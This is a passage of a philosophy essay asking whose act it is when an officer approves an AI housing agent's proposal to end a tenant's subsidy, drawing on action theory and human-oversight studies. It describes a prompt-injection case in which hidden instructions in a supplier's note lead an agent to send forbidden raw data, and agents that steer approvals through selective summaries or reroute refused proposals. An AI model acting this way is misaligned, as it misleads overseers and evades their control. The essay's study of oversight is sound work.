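List says that being a moral agent requires more than being an intentional agent. He notes that adult humans have beliefs and goals and can also reason about what they ought to do. Popa similarly accepts that AI systems can have a minimal kind of agency but denies that they can be morally responsible. To have minimal agency, a system must be distinct from its environment and act in it on its own, according to a goal or norm.

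The housing agent could meet all three conditions without knowing that it was treating anyone unfairly. In that case, nobody would deserve blame for doing the act, though the officer, the manager and the office might all deserve blame for other things. This result may be uncomfortable, but it does not show that the agent did not act.

### Where the system's goals come from

Popa's own argument also counts against the view. She argues that an AI system's goals always derive from human goals. She imagines software that monitors a user's mental health. When the information is ambiguous, the software overestimates the risk of self-harm and advises the user to seek help. To explain this fully, we need to know that its designers wanted to encourage people to seek help and preferred a false alarm to a missed warning. The software may set sub-goals of its own, such as giving a particular piece of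 advice to a particular user, but these serve an end that people chose.

Chai and Railton largely agree that current AI systems get their end goals from outside. For example, a passenger tells a driverless car where to go, and the car works out how to get there. But Chai and Railton deny that all agents must get their end goals this way, since people and animals form and change their own. They treat the present limits of AI systems as a fact about those systems, not about agency itself.

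The argument that the result is the system's act depends on tracing the result back to its origin, so it matters where the agent's goals came from. If the agent's plan came from the office's policy, it is not obvious why the tracing should stop at the agent. By the same reasoning, the result might be something the office did, with the agent as no more than a condition of it.

One answer distinguishes a goal from its application. The policy explains why the office ends some subsidies, but only the agent's selection explains why it ended this one. A person can also act while pursuing someone else's goal. Ana did not set the income limit, and she may think it too low, yet she acts when she enforces it. Popa would say that adult humans, unlike AI systems, can also pursue goals of their own. This difference may be why Ana could resign over the policy and the software could not, but enforcing somebody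 else's policy can still be an act.

This answer is stronger the more the agent had to decide. The tenant's record showed wages well above the limit, and almost anyone applying the policy to that record would have proposed ending her subsidy. The policy and the false record together explain most of what happened, so the agent's selection adds little to the explanation.

Other systems have more latitude. Chai and Railton describe an agent that someone asks to find and buy a cinema ticket for a given evening. It checks the schedules and reviews, considers what the person has liked before and buys a ticket. The person wanted to see a film, but the system picked which one. If the agent had first sent its choice to the person, who approved it without looking, the case for saying that the system chose the film would be much stronger than the case for saying that the housing agent chose the tenant.

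### If the system is not an agent

Even if the housing agent cannot act at all, a defender of the view can still argue that the act is not the approver's by appealing to Buckareff's example of a brain implant. The implant is not an agent, but it makes the chain heteromesial because it acts by proxy for the surgeon who designed it. Buckareff uses "by proxy" more loosely here than Ludwig does, since the implant does not accept any role.

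The housing agent is similar in one respect, because it will carry out an officer's decision to end a subsidy only if the decision matches a proposal it has already generated under someone else's rules. If that makes it the kind of device Buckareff describes, the outcome may be the act of the people whose intentions the rules express.

Those people are probably not the developers, if the developers are a company that sells the same software to many offices. The company intends the software to apply whatever rules its customers enter. The housing office is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, and it entered the rule about the income limit, so it looks more like Buckareff's surgeon than the company does. This would change if the company had built in its own rule, such as ending subsidies in doubtful cases to make the product look effective. The software would then serve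 the company's aim every time it applied that rule.

Neither the company nor the office foresaw a proposal about this tenant, but either may still have intended one. Buckareff imagines that Maria intends to donate to Oxfam, while Mary, a neuroscientist, intends her to donate to some famine relief organisation, no matter which. Mary intervenes to make sure Maria donates. Buckareff counts this as heteromesial deviance even though Mary's intention is more general than Maria's. An intention can therefore cover a result the person never specifically had in mind.

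However, Maria's donation really is a donation to famine relief, whereas the tenant was not above the income limit. Ending the tenant's subsidy does not fit an intention to end the subsidies of people who earn too much, but it does fit an intention to end subsidies wherever the records show too high an income. An office that had not considered bad records might not be able to say which it intended. The company's intention that the software should work as configured also covers the result, but it covers nearly everything else the software might do, so it is hardly an intention to end this subsidy.

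Popa discusses how to trace unforeseen behaviour back to human beings. In one of her examples, a rover on Mars learns new ways to explore and falls into a hole. She argues that we should assess this against the goal of exploring the planet, and that the designers should have planned for such a fall, for instance by adding extra sensors. That seems right as a claim about responsibility, but the designers did not drive the rover into the hole, and the fall is not their act just because they should have prevented it.

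Another weakness of the comparison with the implant is that the second agent in Buckareff's cases can ensure the intended result, whereas the office has no such power over Ana, who can refuse. It can count on Ben, but only because of his own habit, which nobody else controls. Buckareff also says that outside interference undermines agency particularly when the person is not knowingly cooperating with the other agent. Both officers know they are working with the office's system, although Ben does not know what he is helping it do this time. The fallback therefore gives some reason to look beyond Ben to the office, but very little reason to deny that Ana acted.

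### Whether a proposal is only advice

A critic might say that this view gives too much weight to the proposal, which is only advice. If a financial adviser tells a client to sell her shares and she does, the sale is her act. This is true even if the adviser picked the shares and the day and gave all the reasons, and even if she always follows his advice without thinking.

The comparison fits some systems. Chai and Railton describe AI systems in "smart glasses" that give the wearer instructions for a task, such as the next step in a repair. The system perceives the situation directly but affects it only through the wearer. The wearer makes the repair, even when following the instructions exactly.

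The housing agent is more like a surgeon than an adviser. A surgeon recommends an operation, the patient signs a consent form, and the surgeon operates. The surgeon performed the operation even though the patient was free to refuse and may have thought hard about it. If approval works like consent, even Ana's careful approval only permits the agent to act. This is the best way to extend the view beyond Ben's case.

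But approval and consent differ in whose power the person exercises. A patient who consents gives up her right to be left alone, and the surgeon must still use skill and judgement to do the rest. Ana exercises the office's power to decide the case rather than giving up a right of her own, and once she has decided, the agent has nothing left to judge. The agent would be more like the surgeon if, after her approval, it also had to decide how much notice to give or whether to recover earlier payments.

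The approver's options also matter. An officer who can change a proposal, for example by replacing an immediate stop with a month's notice, decides part of the plan herself. If she can only accept or refuse, the details remain the agent's. A proposal also becomes more than advice if refusing it is harder than approving it, for instance because an officer must write a page of reasons for every refusal and none for an approval. She may then approve partly because of that pressure, when she should be relying on good reasons, although the pressure usually comes from people, not the software.

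Whoever makes a proposal can also shape its approval by controlling what the approver knows. American employment lawyers call it a "cat's paw" case when a biased subordinate gets an unsuspecting manager to dismiss somebody. The manager may decide in good faith and still do what the subordinate wanted.

The housing agent does not need a bias to have a similar effect. An officer might weigh every summary carefully, and refuse any case that looked weak, without ever opening a file. Her approval is not automatic, but the agent selected everything she weighs. If its two-line summary leaves out an exemption that the file plainly mentions, she will not catch the omission, because she judges the case as the agent presents it. The more an approver depends on the summary, the more the agent determines what she will find reasonable.

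## The views that it is a joint act or the organisation's act

The officer has the authority to end a subsidy, while the housing agent draws up the plan and carries it out. Since each supplies something the other lacks, one might say that they both ended the subsidy. This can mean three things, some much easier to defend than others.

### What "both did it" can mean

When two people carry a piano upstairs, there is one act, and both are agents of it. If Ana and the housing agent ended the subsidy in the same way, ending it was a joint act.

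Two people can also bring about one result through separate acts. A cook salts the soup, and a waiter who does not know this salts it again. Between them they spoil the soup, but they do not work together as the piano carriers did. Similarly, the housing subsidy ended because the agent proposed ending it and the officer approved the proposal.

Finally, one outcome can belong to each party under a different description. A mayor and a team of welders can both say they built a bridge, because the mayor had it built and the welders put it together.

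The claim that there were two acts is the easiest to defend. It is as true of Ben and the agent as of Ana and the agent, if software can act at all. But we learn little from it, because knowing who proposed and who approved does not settle who ended the subsidy.

The claim about descriptions shows how the officers differ. Ana decided that this tenant's subsidy should end, and the agent carried out her decision. Ben only allowed item 212 to proceed, so nobody weighed the evidence unless the agent's comparison of two records counts as weighing it. If the tenant asks who considered her case, the office can name Ana if she handled the proposal, but it can't honestly name anyone if Ben did.

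The claim that they performed a joint act is the most ambitious, and it needs an account of what makes an act joint.

### Shared intention

One of the central questions about acting together, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, is whether we can explain it with the concepts we already use for individual action. Michael Bratman thinks we can. On his account, two friends share an intention to cook a dinner if they meet three conditions:

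- Each friend intends that the two of them cook the dinner.
- Each intends that they do so because of both friends' intentions, and through detailed plans that fit together. If one plans to serve fish and the other lamb, their plans do not fit.
- All this is common knowledge, meaning that each friend knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

Bratman adds that the cooking itself is joint only if there is mutual responsiveness, a condition that *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* also discusses. Each friend must adjust to what the other intends and does, to make the dinner they both want.

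Ana could meet the first condition by intending that "we" end the subsidy, though it is more natural to say that she intends to end it and uses the agent to do so. The condition is harder for the agent to meet. Even if the agent meets the functional conditions of agency and has the goal of ending subsidies above the limit, that would not be enough, because Bratman's account requires a goal that includes Ana's part.

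One can check for such a goal by imagining that the office accidentally switches off the approval step. A singer in a duet notices that something has gone wrong when their partner falls silent. If the housing agent simply went on stopping payments, it had only been waiting for Ana's approval, without having her approval as part of its goal. A system could perhaps have a goal that includes her approval, but the office does not need one that does.

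Fitting plans are easier to achieve. If Ana asked for a month's notice and the agent revised its proposal to match, their plans would come close to fitting. Ana and the agent would also be responding to each other, especially if the agent learned from her refusals and started to flag the exemptions she had found.

Common knowledge is harder to establish. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, point out that when people delegate work to other people, they can check that they understand each other by talking. A manager can ask a subordinate whether he sees why something matters, and correct him if he does not. They argue that this is not reliably possible with an AI agent, because a conversation may not change its underlying dispositions. The housing agent might explain fluently why exemptions matter and still overlook them.

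Ben himself does not meet the conditions for a joint act. He has no intention concerning this tenant's subsidy, so he does not intend that he and the agent end it. He also does not respond to the agent's proposals, since he gives all of them the same answer. These doubts about a joint act would remain even if the agent were a human colleague, whereas in Ana's case the doubts mostly concern the software.

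Two parties who fail these conditions may still have acted together, because Bratman offers the conditions as sufficient, not necessary. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman 2008) also covers only small-scale cases in which nobody has authority over anybody else, such as a duet but not an orchestra with a conductor. Approval is more like the orchestra, because Ana can refuse the agent's proposal and the agent cannot overrule her.

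Ludwig gives a less demanding account in *The Ontology of Collective Action*. He argues that "we built a boat", when it refers to a single boat, means that there was one building of a boat, and that each of us, and nobody else, was an agent of it. We need not have intended to build a boat. Ludwig imagines people who mean to build a tree house but take the wrong plans and end up with a boat. They built it together, but not intentionally.

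So Ben and the agent might have ended the subsidy together without sharing an intention to do so. As with the accordion effect, whether they did depends on the verb. Both of them helped to bring about the subsidy's end, which is enough if ending a subsidy requires only that. But if it requires using the office's authority, only Ben did so, and the act was not joint.

### Collaboration in unequal roles

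Bratman sets unequal relationships aside, but Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, makes them central. He accepts that self-driving cars and military robots are agents of a kind, because they pursue goals, respond to their surroundings and follow rules. But he calls their agency "supervised and deferential", since somebody with authority watches them and can stop them or take control.

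Nyholm holds that whether a supervised agent acts alone depends on who initiated the activity. A child who decides to play with its toys while its parents watch is acting on its own. If a parent tells the child to rake leaves and watches to make sure it does so properly, they are collaborating, even if the child does most of the work. A self-driving car is like the child raking leaves, because the passenger chooses the destination.

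Two parties can act jointly even if only one of them is responsible. In Nyholm's example, an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would give orders if necessary. They rob the bank together, but we hold the adult responsible. Nyholm takes the same view of a person who supervises a car on autopilot and would take over if needed.

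This fits Ana fairly well, except that Nyholm's adult both starts the robbery and supervises it, whereas Ana only supervises. The housing office set the goal of ending subsidies above the limit, and the agent starts each case. By Nyholm's test of who took the initiative, the agent is collaborating with the office at least as much as with Ana.

The account is much less convincing for Ben. The supervisors in Nyholm's examples, like Frankfurt's driver, are ready to step in, and Ben is not. If the adult had fallen asleep during the robbery, he would still have started it, which seems enough to make it partly his. Ben did not start anything and was not really supervising, so his part in the collaboration was little more than pressing the button.

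Nyholm suggests deciding which people are most responsible by asking, among other things, who can stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it and who broadly understands how it works. Ben can stop item 212, and he is well placed to open the file. But the agent follows the office's preferences, and the office is better placed to notice that he has approved 211 items in a row. The people who configured the system probably understand it best. Most of the answers therefore suggest that the office is more responsible than Ben, just as Nyholm looks mainly to the engineers when a car's makers monitor and update it.

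Nyholm adds that responsibility can also come from a person's role. Ben may be answerable because reviewing proposals is his job. But then his job explains his responsibility, and the idea of a collaboration adds nothing to the explanation. Nyholm also accepts that his account does not cover machines that people can no longer control. Ben still has control, though he does not use it.

A more general objection is that supervision is not enough for collaboration. A woman who walks behind a robotic lawnmower, ready to switch it off, is supervising it. She wants her lawn cut, but supervising the mower doesn't require the two of them to share the aim of cutting it together. If it ruins a neighbour's flowerbed, we can explain why she has to answer for the damage by saying that she was using the mower, as we would if her dog had dug up the flowers while working for her. On this reading, Ana is using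 the housing agent, which returns us to the view that the outcome is the approver's act.

### The co-agency framework

*From Assistants to Agents*, a 2026 article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, offers a framework for analysing "human–AI co-agency". Its author explains in *Behind the Paper* that AI systems often act within structures of delegation and supervision. We therefore cannot understand responsibility by looking only at the machine or only at its user. In another post, *From Fear to Framework*, the author sets out four dimensions:

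- initiative, or who sets the process in motion
- decision scope, or what kinds of decisions people delegate and how much depends on them
- oversight, or who can monitor, review, intervene or revise
- responsibility attribution, or who remains answerable when an outcome is harmful or disputed

In the housing office, the agent takes the initiative in each case, within a process that the office designed. The decision scope is also the same for both officers, since a tenant's subsidy is at stake. The officers differ in oversight. Both can review a proposal, but the paper distinguishes substantive from symbolic review when discussing public administration, and this distinction separates Ana from Ben.

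The framework helps identify what an office could change. For example, the office could narrow the decision scope by letting the agent propose only warning letters. This would make it less dangerous for Ben to rubber-stamp proposals, though it wouldn't make him more careful.

However, the framework does not explain what makes a review substantive or how to combine the answers on the four dimensions. If the agent has the initiative and Ben has the oversight, that does not establish whose act the result is. Responsibility is one of the four dimensions, so whoever applies the framework has to decide it separately and cannot derive it from the other three. The author concedes something similar about education, where the framework is meant to make questions more visible and leave educators to answer them. For government, the author wants accountability to stay with institutions.

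### The housing office as the agent

The housing office bought the system, set the quota and wrote the rule that a subsidy ends when an officer approves a proposal. The office has the authority to give and end the subsidy, and the tenant will complain to the office. On this view, the office ended the subsidy through Ben and the system, much as a company makes an announcement through its spokesperson.

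This can be true even if neither Ben nor the system intended the result, because an organisation's procedures can produce decisions that none of its members would have made. Suppose a panel of three people may end a subsidy only if the tenant's income is above the limit, no exemption applies and the tenant has received proper notice. Each member thinks that exactly one condition is not met, but each has a different one in mind, so all three would keep the subsidy. But if the panel votes on the conditions one at a time, each passes by two votes to one, and the panel ends the subsidy. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and some use it to argue that groups can have minds of their own.

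Ben's case is similar. The agent reports a finding about income, Ben gives his approval, and the office's rule combines the two into a decision. The office's reason for the decision is that the record showed wages above the limit, although this reason played no part in Ben's approval. If organisations can be agents with their own goals, as List and Pettit believe, the office may have ended the subsidy intentionally even though Ben did not.

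An organisation also outlasts its staff. In 1954 the US Supreme Court reversed its 1896 ruling on racial segregation, and Ludwig points out that none of the 1896 judges was still a member. If Ben leaves, the housing office can still restore the subsidy and apologise for ending it.

Approving 300 proposals in a four-hour afternoon leaves 48 seconds for each, which is barely enough to open a file and check a record. The office's real procedure was therefore approval without review, even if its rules tell officers to read each file first. This answers the objection that Ben broke those rules and so perhaps was not acting for the office at all. The answer would be weaker if the office gave each officer ten cases a day. Ben's approvals would still end subsidies in the office's name, but the way the office organised the work would do less to explain why he didn't read the files.

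The office can also be answerable without being at fault. Baum and colleagues argue that whoever sets the rules for an AI agent in advance must answer for what it does, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. This argument is about responsibility and would apply to the office even if ending the subsidy were entirely Ben's act.

### Whether the individuals disappear

A common objection to the organisational view is that it lets individuals avoid responsibility. Ben can say that he only worked there, and so can the manager who set his quota.

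*Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* (Kropp and Renner, 2026) also uses the term "co-agency", but in a separate, sociological account of healthcare. It illustrates the worry with a boy whose handwashing began as a sensible precaution during the COVID-19 pandemic and became a compulsion. His family considers a wristband that would alert him to rising stress. Kropp and Renner observe that people as well as machines can behave automatically. By the 212th item, Ben is also behaving this way.

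But they then argue that we cannot attribute responsibility to separate actors, human or digital, because it arises from the relations between them. This would not satisfy a tenant who wants to know why nobody opened her file. The relations between Ben, his manager and the software may explain why he was unlikely to open it, but Ben could still have opened it, and the manager could have set a lower quota.

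An organisation might also try to blame its software. *Agents Without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) discusses a possible incentive to convince the public that AI models are "agentic", since this can shift blame from companies and developers to opaque neural networks. The housing office could likewise misuse the claim that it and the agent ended the subsidy together.

The organisational view can still treat individuals as agents. Ludwig thinks only individuals are agents, and that talk of what a group did is a way of talking about what its members did. He explains the Supreme Court's reversal by comparing "the Supreme Court" to a phrase like "the president", which picks out different people at different times. On his view, any blame for what the office did must fall on individuals, though it need not be divided into separate shares. Philosophers who think organisations are agents can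 also accept that organisations act through people, and that those people act too.

Some evidence indicates that people judge blame in this way. *In the loop, out of sync* describes an experiment in which 520 participants read about a patient who died after a hospital's AI system wrongly classed them as low priority. In some versions, the system met two requirements for human control: it responded to the reasons people would consider decisive, and somebody involved understood it. When it did not meet them, participants put more blame on the IT staff and the hospital's board, but blame for the nurse who operated the system did not change significantly. The experiment measured blame, not judgements about whose act it was, but it suggests that people can blame an organisation more without blaming the individual less.

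### What a joint act explains

The joint-act view is most useful when the approver and the system work out the result together. Suppose Ana replaces the immediate stop with a month's notice. The agent finds that the month would run past the end of the tenancy, and she settles on two weeks. Calling the result Ana's act alone leaves out the agent's part in shaping it, while calling it the agent's act doesn't explain why the agent gave up its first plan. The joint-act view also lets us credit Ana with a careful decision without denying what the agent contributed, whereas the other two views credit the act to only one of them.

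The main weakness of the joint view is that it can apply to any outcome with several causes. Like Davidson's version of the accordion effect, it can also include the employer and the manager. Ludwig accepts that any random group of agents who each do something also do something together, so a baker in Lyon who bakes a loaf and a student in Oslo who posts a letter have done something together. This is harmless as a point about language, but we learn very little from "they did it together" unless we add a condition about how the parties were related.

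It is hard to find a condition for joint action that includes the right people. If each party has to adjust to the other in pursuit of a shared end, the employer is excluded, but so is Ben. If knowingly taking part in ending subsidies is enough, Ben is included and the employer is not. But this condition also includes the manager, and even a technician who keeps the system running and knows what it is for.

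## What an approval must do to make the outcome the approver's

Ana and Ben both knew what the button was for and both pressed it, so listing who took part in ending the subsidy does not distinguish them. The views differ mainly on what an approval must contribute for the outcome to be the approver's own act. John Bishop's work on causal chains that run through a second agent suggests that this depends on who makes the final decision.

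### The last word on the system's plan

Bishop denies that Peacocke's patient acts, because her movement is wholly up to the neurophysiologist. Bishop adds, in a passage that Buckareff quotes, that she has no further control once she has formed her intention. More generally, a second agent takes over an act from a first when what happens next is wholly up to the second.

In the housing office, the agent sends Ana, the officer, a proposal to end the subsidy and can then do nothing more to end it. The payment stops only if she decides that it should. She therefore takes over the act, but unless she can edit the plan, she decides only whether it goes ahead.

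The same seems true of Ben. Item 212 waited for his answer, and he could have refused it. On Bishop's account, his habit of approving everything makes no difference, just as the neurophysiologist's policy of matching the patient's intentions makes none. On a strict reading of the test, the outcome is as much Ben's act as Ana's.

Buckareff gives a reason to read it less strictly. He imagines neuroscientists who have pledged always to help a man achieve his own goals, regardless of what they want. He compares them to a reliable prosthesis and holds, citing Bishop, that they and the man would share responsibility for the man's decision. This suggests looking at both whether the second party has the power to decide and whether it uses that power. Ana uses hers and takes over the act, while Ben passes on the agent's plan without using his.

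An everyday case supports this reading. A doorman who lets in everyone who rings could turn any of them away, but he does not decide who visits the building. If he checked each caller and found nobody suspicious, the same people would get in, but he would have decided to admit each of them. Still, the comparison with the pledged helpers does not free Ben of responsibility, because the helpers share responsibility for the result.

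An officer also has less say over the outcome the more easily the system can get around a refusal. Suppose the housing agent sends every refused proposal to the next free officer. Ana refuses one, and Ben later approves it. Ana's refusal did not stop the proposal, and if Ben had refused too, the agent would have sent it to someone else.

### The last word on the approver's decision

After Ana presses the button, the housing agent becomes the second party, and the same test applies to what it does with her decision. If it stops exactly the payment she approved, it resembles the assistant who holds the wires together. But if she approves "end the subsidy", and the agent chooses the date and decides to inform the tenant's landlord, then Ana ended the subsidy but did not inform the landlord.

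One way to check whether an outcome is the approver's is to see how much of her decision the system responds to. If Ana had approved ending the subsidy in March instead of January, would the agent have waited until March? If the agent responds only to her yes, then the agent or whoever configured it chose everything else about the outcome.

Bishop also requires that any feedback about a movement return to the person who is acting. By analogy, Ana should see what the agent is doing with her approval in time to correct it. However, *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* describes a case in which feedback is not enough. Somebody tries to steer her own movements by watching mirrors and fake images. Information reaches her, but she moves as she intended only by accident. The article suggests that Bishop would have to require the information to come from the movement itself, which raises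 other problems. An office could make a similar mistake with a screen that displays "done as approved" after every approval, whatever the agent has done, because the message would give Ana no control.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a better safeguard. The software records the tool, file and recipient from the calls an agent makes, not from the agent's description of them. It ties the person's approval to those details and checks again if they change after the review. The approver therefore makes the final decision on whatever the prompt specifies, but not on anything it leaves open.

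### From the last word to three conditions

If approvers must use their authority to decide as well as have it, we need to know what using it involves. Most work on this concerns responsibility. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Trystan Goetze sets out the standard view that people are responsible for something if they controlled the actions that caused it and were in a position to know what they were doing. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power over the system or its effects, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. They hold that the first three are together sufficient for moral responsibility.

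We need to change these conditions before we can use them to decide whose act an outcome is. Ben could have known what he was doing, because the file was one click away, and that may be enough to make him responsible. But he did not know, so he did not intentionally end this tenant's subsidy. Fitting intentions are unnecessary. An officer who read every page and then approved out of spite would be a terrible safeguard, but ending the subsidy would be entirely her act.

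The remaining conditions are control, knowledge and alternatives. The approval must respond to reasons, the approver must understand the action under the description that matters, and she must have a real option to refuse. An approver who doesn't meet these conditions may still have ended the subsidy in the way that Davidson's man alerted the prowler, by turning on a light without knowing anyone was there. An approver who meets them brings about the outcome intentionally and by her own judgement.

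### Control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, which is close to Frankfurt's idea of guidance, people control an action if the process that led to it is their own and is moderately responsive to reasons. A responsive process recognises strong reasons for doing something else and acts on them in a wide enough range of circumstances. Someone can recognise such a reason without being able to act on it, as when a man with agoraphobia sees that he ought to go out and help somebody in the street but cannot bring himself to do it.

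Unlike Ben's approval, Ana's came from a responsive process. The theory requires only moderate responsiveness, so she does not have to be able to notice every possible error.

On this theory, Ben lacked control even though he is as competent as Ana and would have judged the case just as well if he had opened the file. The theory concerns the process a person actually used, and opening the file would have been a different process. We imagine different contents in the file only to find out what the actual process was like. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly deny that a person has meaningful control when the task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", a phrase they take from earlier work on weapons.

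They restate responsiveness as "tracking", a term from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. In their example, rain has stopped today's Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal, and the BBC is showing last year's final between the same two players. A viewer who thinks the match is live sees Federer about to win, concludes that he will beat Nadal today, and switches off. Federer also wins today's match, so the viewer's belief is true. But he would have believed it even if Federer had lost, so he does not know it.

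Most of Ben's approvals are like the viewer's belief. If nine out of ten proposals are sound, about the same share of his approvals will be correct, even though he judged hardly any of the proposals.

An approver can also track the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow in the wolf pictures. Similarly, an officer who approves fluent summaries and refuses clumsy ones will have a good record as long as the agent's worst proposals also have the worst-written summaries.

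An outcome is the approver's act only if the approver weighed the reasons that made the difference. Tracking alone does not show this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond to the reasons of some relevant human being, who may be a designer or a policymaker rather than the operator. The housing system might meet this requirement through the office's rules, even with Ben as the approver.

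Ana's case presents the opposite difficulty, since she weighed the reasons and still got the answer wrong. Because the record was false, the arrangement as a whole failed to track the tenant's income. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a military example of this sort of failure. They say a British defence system in the Falklands War classified an Argentinian missile as friendly because allies used the same type. The commanders wanted to stop enemy missiles, but the misclassification kept the system from doing so. The control condition for an approval is narrower, because it concerns only the approver's part in the arrangement. Ana met it, since she would have responded to any strong reason available to her. Ending the subsidy was therefore her act, even though it was a mistake.

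Ben might meet Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the process be the person's own if he decided weeks ago to let the agent's proposals through. Somebody who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has likewise chosen that method and cannot blame the coin. Philosophers call it "tracing" when they base responsibility on an earlier choice like this, as with a drunk driver who could not control the car but chose to drink. Tracing may well make Ben responsible for the result, but it does not show that he judged the tenant's case, just as the driver's decision to drink does not show that he hit the wall on purpose.

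### Knowledge

Which description of the action matters depends on what we want to know. The tenant wants to know who ended her subsidy and why, so an officer who knows only that he is approving item 212 does not know enough. But he doesn't need to know how the payment software works. Sterz and colleagues also allow overseers to be ignorant of some aspects of a situation, provided they know enough to fulfill their role.

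An approver can read every prompt carefully and still fail this condition if the steps she approves together have a result she never approved. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file's name looks ordinary. Only the earlier steps show that sending it would break the user's instruction.

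This could happen in the housing office without any attack. Suppose that over three weeks Ana approves sending all letters by email, deleting email addresses that tenants have not confirmed for a year, and ending subsidies when a tenant does not answer a letter within 14 days. Each change is reasonable, but together they end the subsidy of a tenant who never received a letter. Ana made all three changes intentionally, but she did not intentionally end anybody's subsidy without notice. If three officers had approved one change each, it would be even harder to find anyone who knew what the three approvals would do together.

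Hossain and colleagues tested how much the information in a prompt matters. They gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 proposals each, half of which broke the user's instructions, and assigned them to one of four approval screens:

- With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55.0% of the harmful proposals.
- When the prompt also showed the exact details of the action, they approved 43.3%.
- When it added the user's original instruction and a log of every earlier step, they approved 32.5%.
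- When it presented the same information as the log but stated the combined effect of the steps, they approved 24.2%.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of stating the combined effect is uncertain, because the estimated difference from the log ranged from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. For harmful proposals that depended on a link across several steps, people approved 7 out of 30 on each screen.

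A participant who approved one of these files under the conventional prompt intentionally sent the file but did not intentionally send forbidden data, and the prompt gave them no way to find out what the file contained. Participants who had the log could have found out. Those who read it but missed the connection still didn't know they were sending forbidden data, while those who never read it were more like an officer who leaves a file unopened.

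### Alternatives

An approver may be unable to refuse even when there is a "refuse" button. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that everyone ignores by default. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that an intervention may be available but not feasible, because it takes too much time or effort, costs too much or conflicts with the organisation's policies. The overseer also needs the authority to intervene.

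Ben's quota complicates the question of whether refusal is feasible. He can refuse any item with one click, but the quota leaves him too little time to check most of the files properly. He could still refuse items at random or refuse all of them, but for most of his queue he cannot refuse an item on its merits.

Monotony can have a similar effect. Sterz and colleagues describe an overseer of self-driving vehicles whose work is so dull that no normal person could keep paying attention. Ben may have been in that state by item 212, even if he had enough time for the file.

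Some experimental evidence suggests that having a real alternative changes how people see their part in an outcome. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, they saw six possible actions and could also reject them all. An AI system left some participants with all six actions and others with four, two or only one. After a final emergency in which every action led to a crash, those with one action felt less responsible than the others, and thought they had contributed less to the crash and known less about it. The differences between having two, four and six actions were not significant, so one real alternative may be enough.

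An ordinary approval prompt resembles the study's one-action version, because the approver can only accept or reject the proposed action. But Faas and colleagues suggest that participants rarely rejected everything because doing so could not resolve the emergency. By contrast, refusing to end a subsidy lets the tenant keep her money, which is what a careful officer would want if the proposal were bad. The study also measured how responsible novices felt in a simulation, not whose act the crash was, so it supports the condition only indirectly.

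Some philosophers, whom Buckareff calls source-compatibilists, would drop the condition that the person could have done otherwise and look only at the process that led to the decision. Suppose the "refuse" button is broken and Ana does not know. She reads the file, finds the grounds good and presses "approve", which stops the payment. She could not have refused, but she never tried to, and the broken button does not seem to make the act any less hers. But if the "approve" button were disconnected too and the payment stopped whatever she did, she would have decided to end the subsidy but would not have ended it herself.

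An approval can therefore make the outcome the approver's even if she had no power to stop the action, provided she is careful and believes she had that power. Lacking the power matters more when approvers know they lack it, because they then have little reason to weigh proposals at all.

### A worked example

The control condition is the easiest to test, because an office can compare how an approver treats good and bad proposals. Suppose Ana and Ben each receive the same 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are bad. Even Ben refuses a few, perhaps when he has time to open some files.

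| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposals approved, out of 900 | 873 (97%) | 891 (99%) |
| Bad proposals approved, out of 100 | 20 (20%) | 96 (96%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 77 points | 3 points |
| All proposals approved | 89.3% | 98.7% |
| d′ | 2.72 | 0.58 |

The gap measures how much a proposal's quality affects the approver's answer. Quality has very little effect on Ben's answers, so his review barely lowers the share of bad proposals, from 10% of those he receives to about 9.7% of those he approves. Of the proposals Ana approves, 2.2% are bad.

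The last row gives d′ ("d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory of how well someone distinguishes two kinds of thing. It assumes that the officer forms an impression of how sound each proposal is and approves those that seem sound enough. Good proposals seem sounder on average, but some bad ones seem sounder than some good ones. If the impressions from good and bad proposals form two bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their peaks, measured in standard deviations.

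To calculate d′, we convert each approval rate into a z-score, which is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. We then subtract the z-score for bad proposals from the z-score for good ones. Ana's d′ is 1.88 − (−0.84) = 2.72, and Ben's is 2.33 − 1.75 = 0.58. Someone who could not tell good proposals from bad would score 0. Ben's score is only a little higher, and it would have been 0 if he had refused one bad proposal instead of four.

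If Ana judged proposals just as well but became so lenient that she approved 99.9% of the good ones, her d′ would still be 2.72, but she would approve about 64% of the bad ones, and the gap between the two rates would fall to about 36 points. She would still recognise the reasons against a proposal but would act on them less often. Fischer and Ravizza hold that control requires both recognising reasons and acting on them, so a high d′ is not enough to establish it.

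The overall approval rate is much less informative. If only 1% of proposals were bad, Ana would approve about 96% of all proposals and Ben about 99%. A manager who saw only these totals might conclude that both were rubber-stamping, but a high approval rate alone doesn't show whether someone is.

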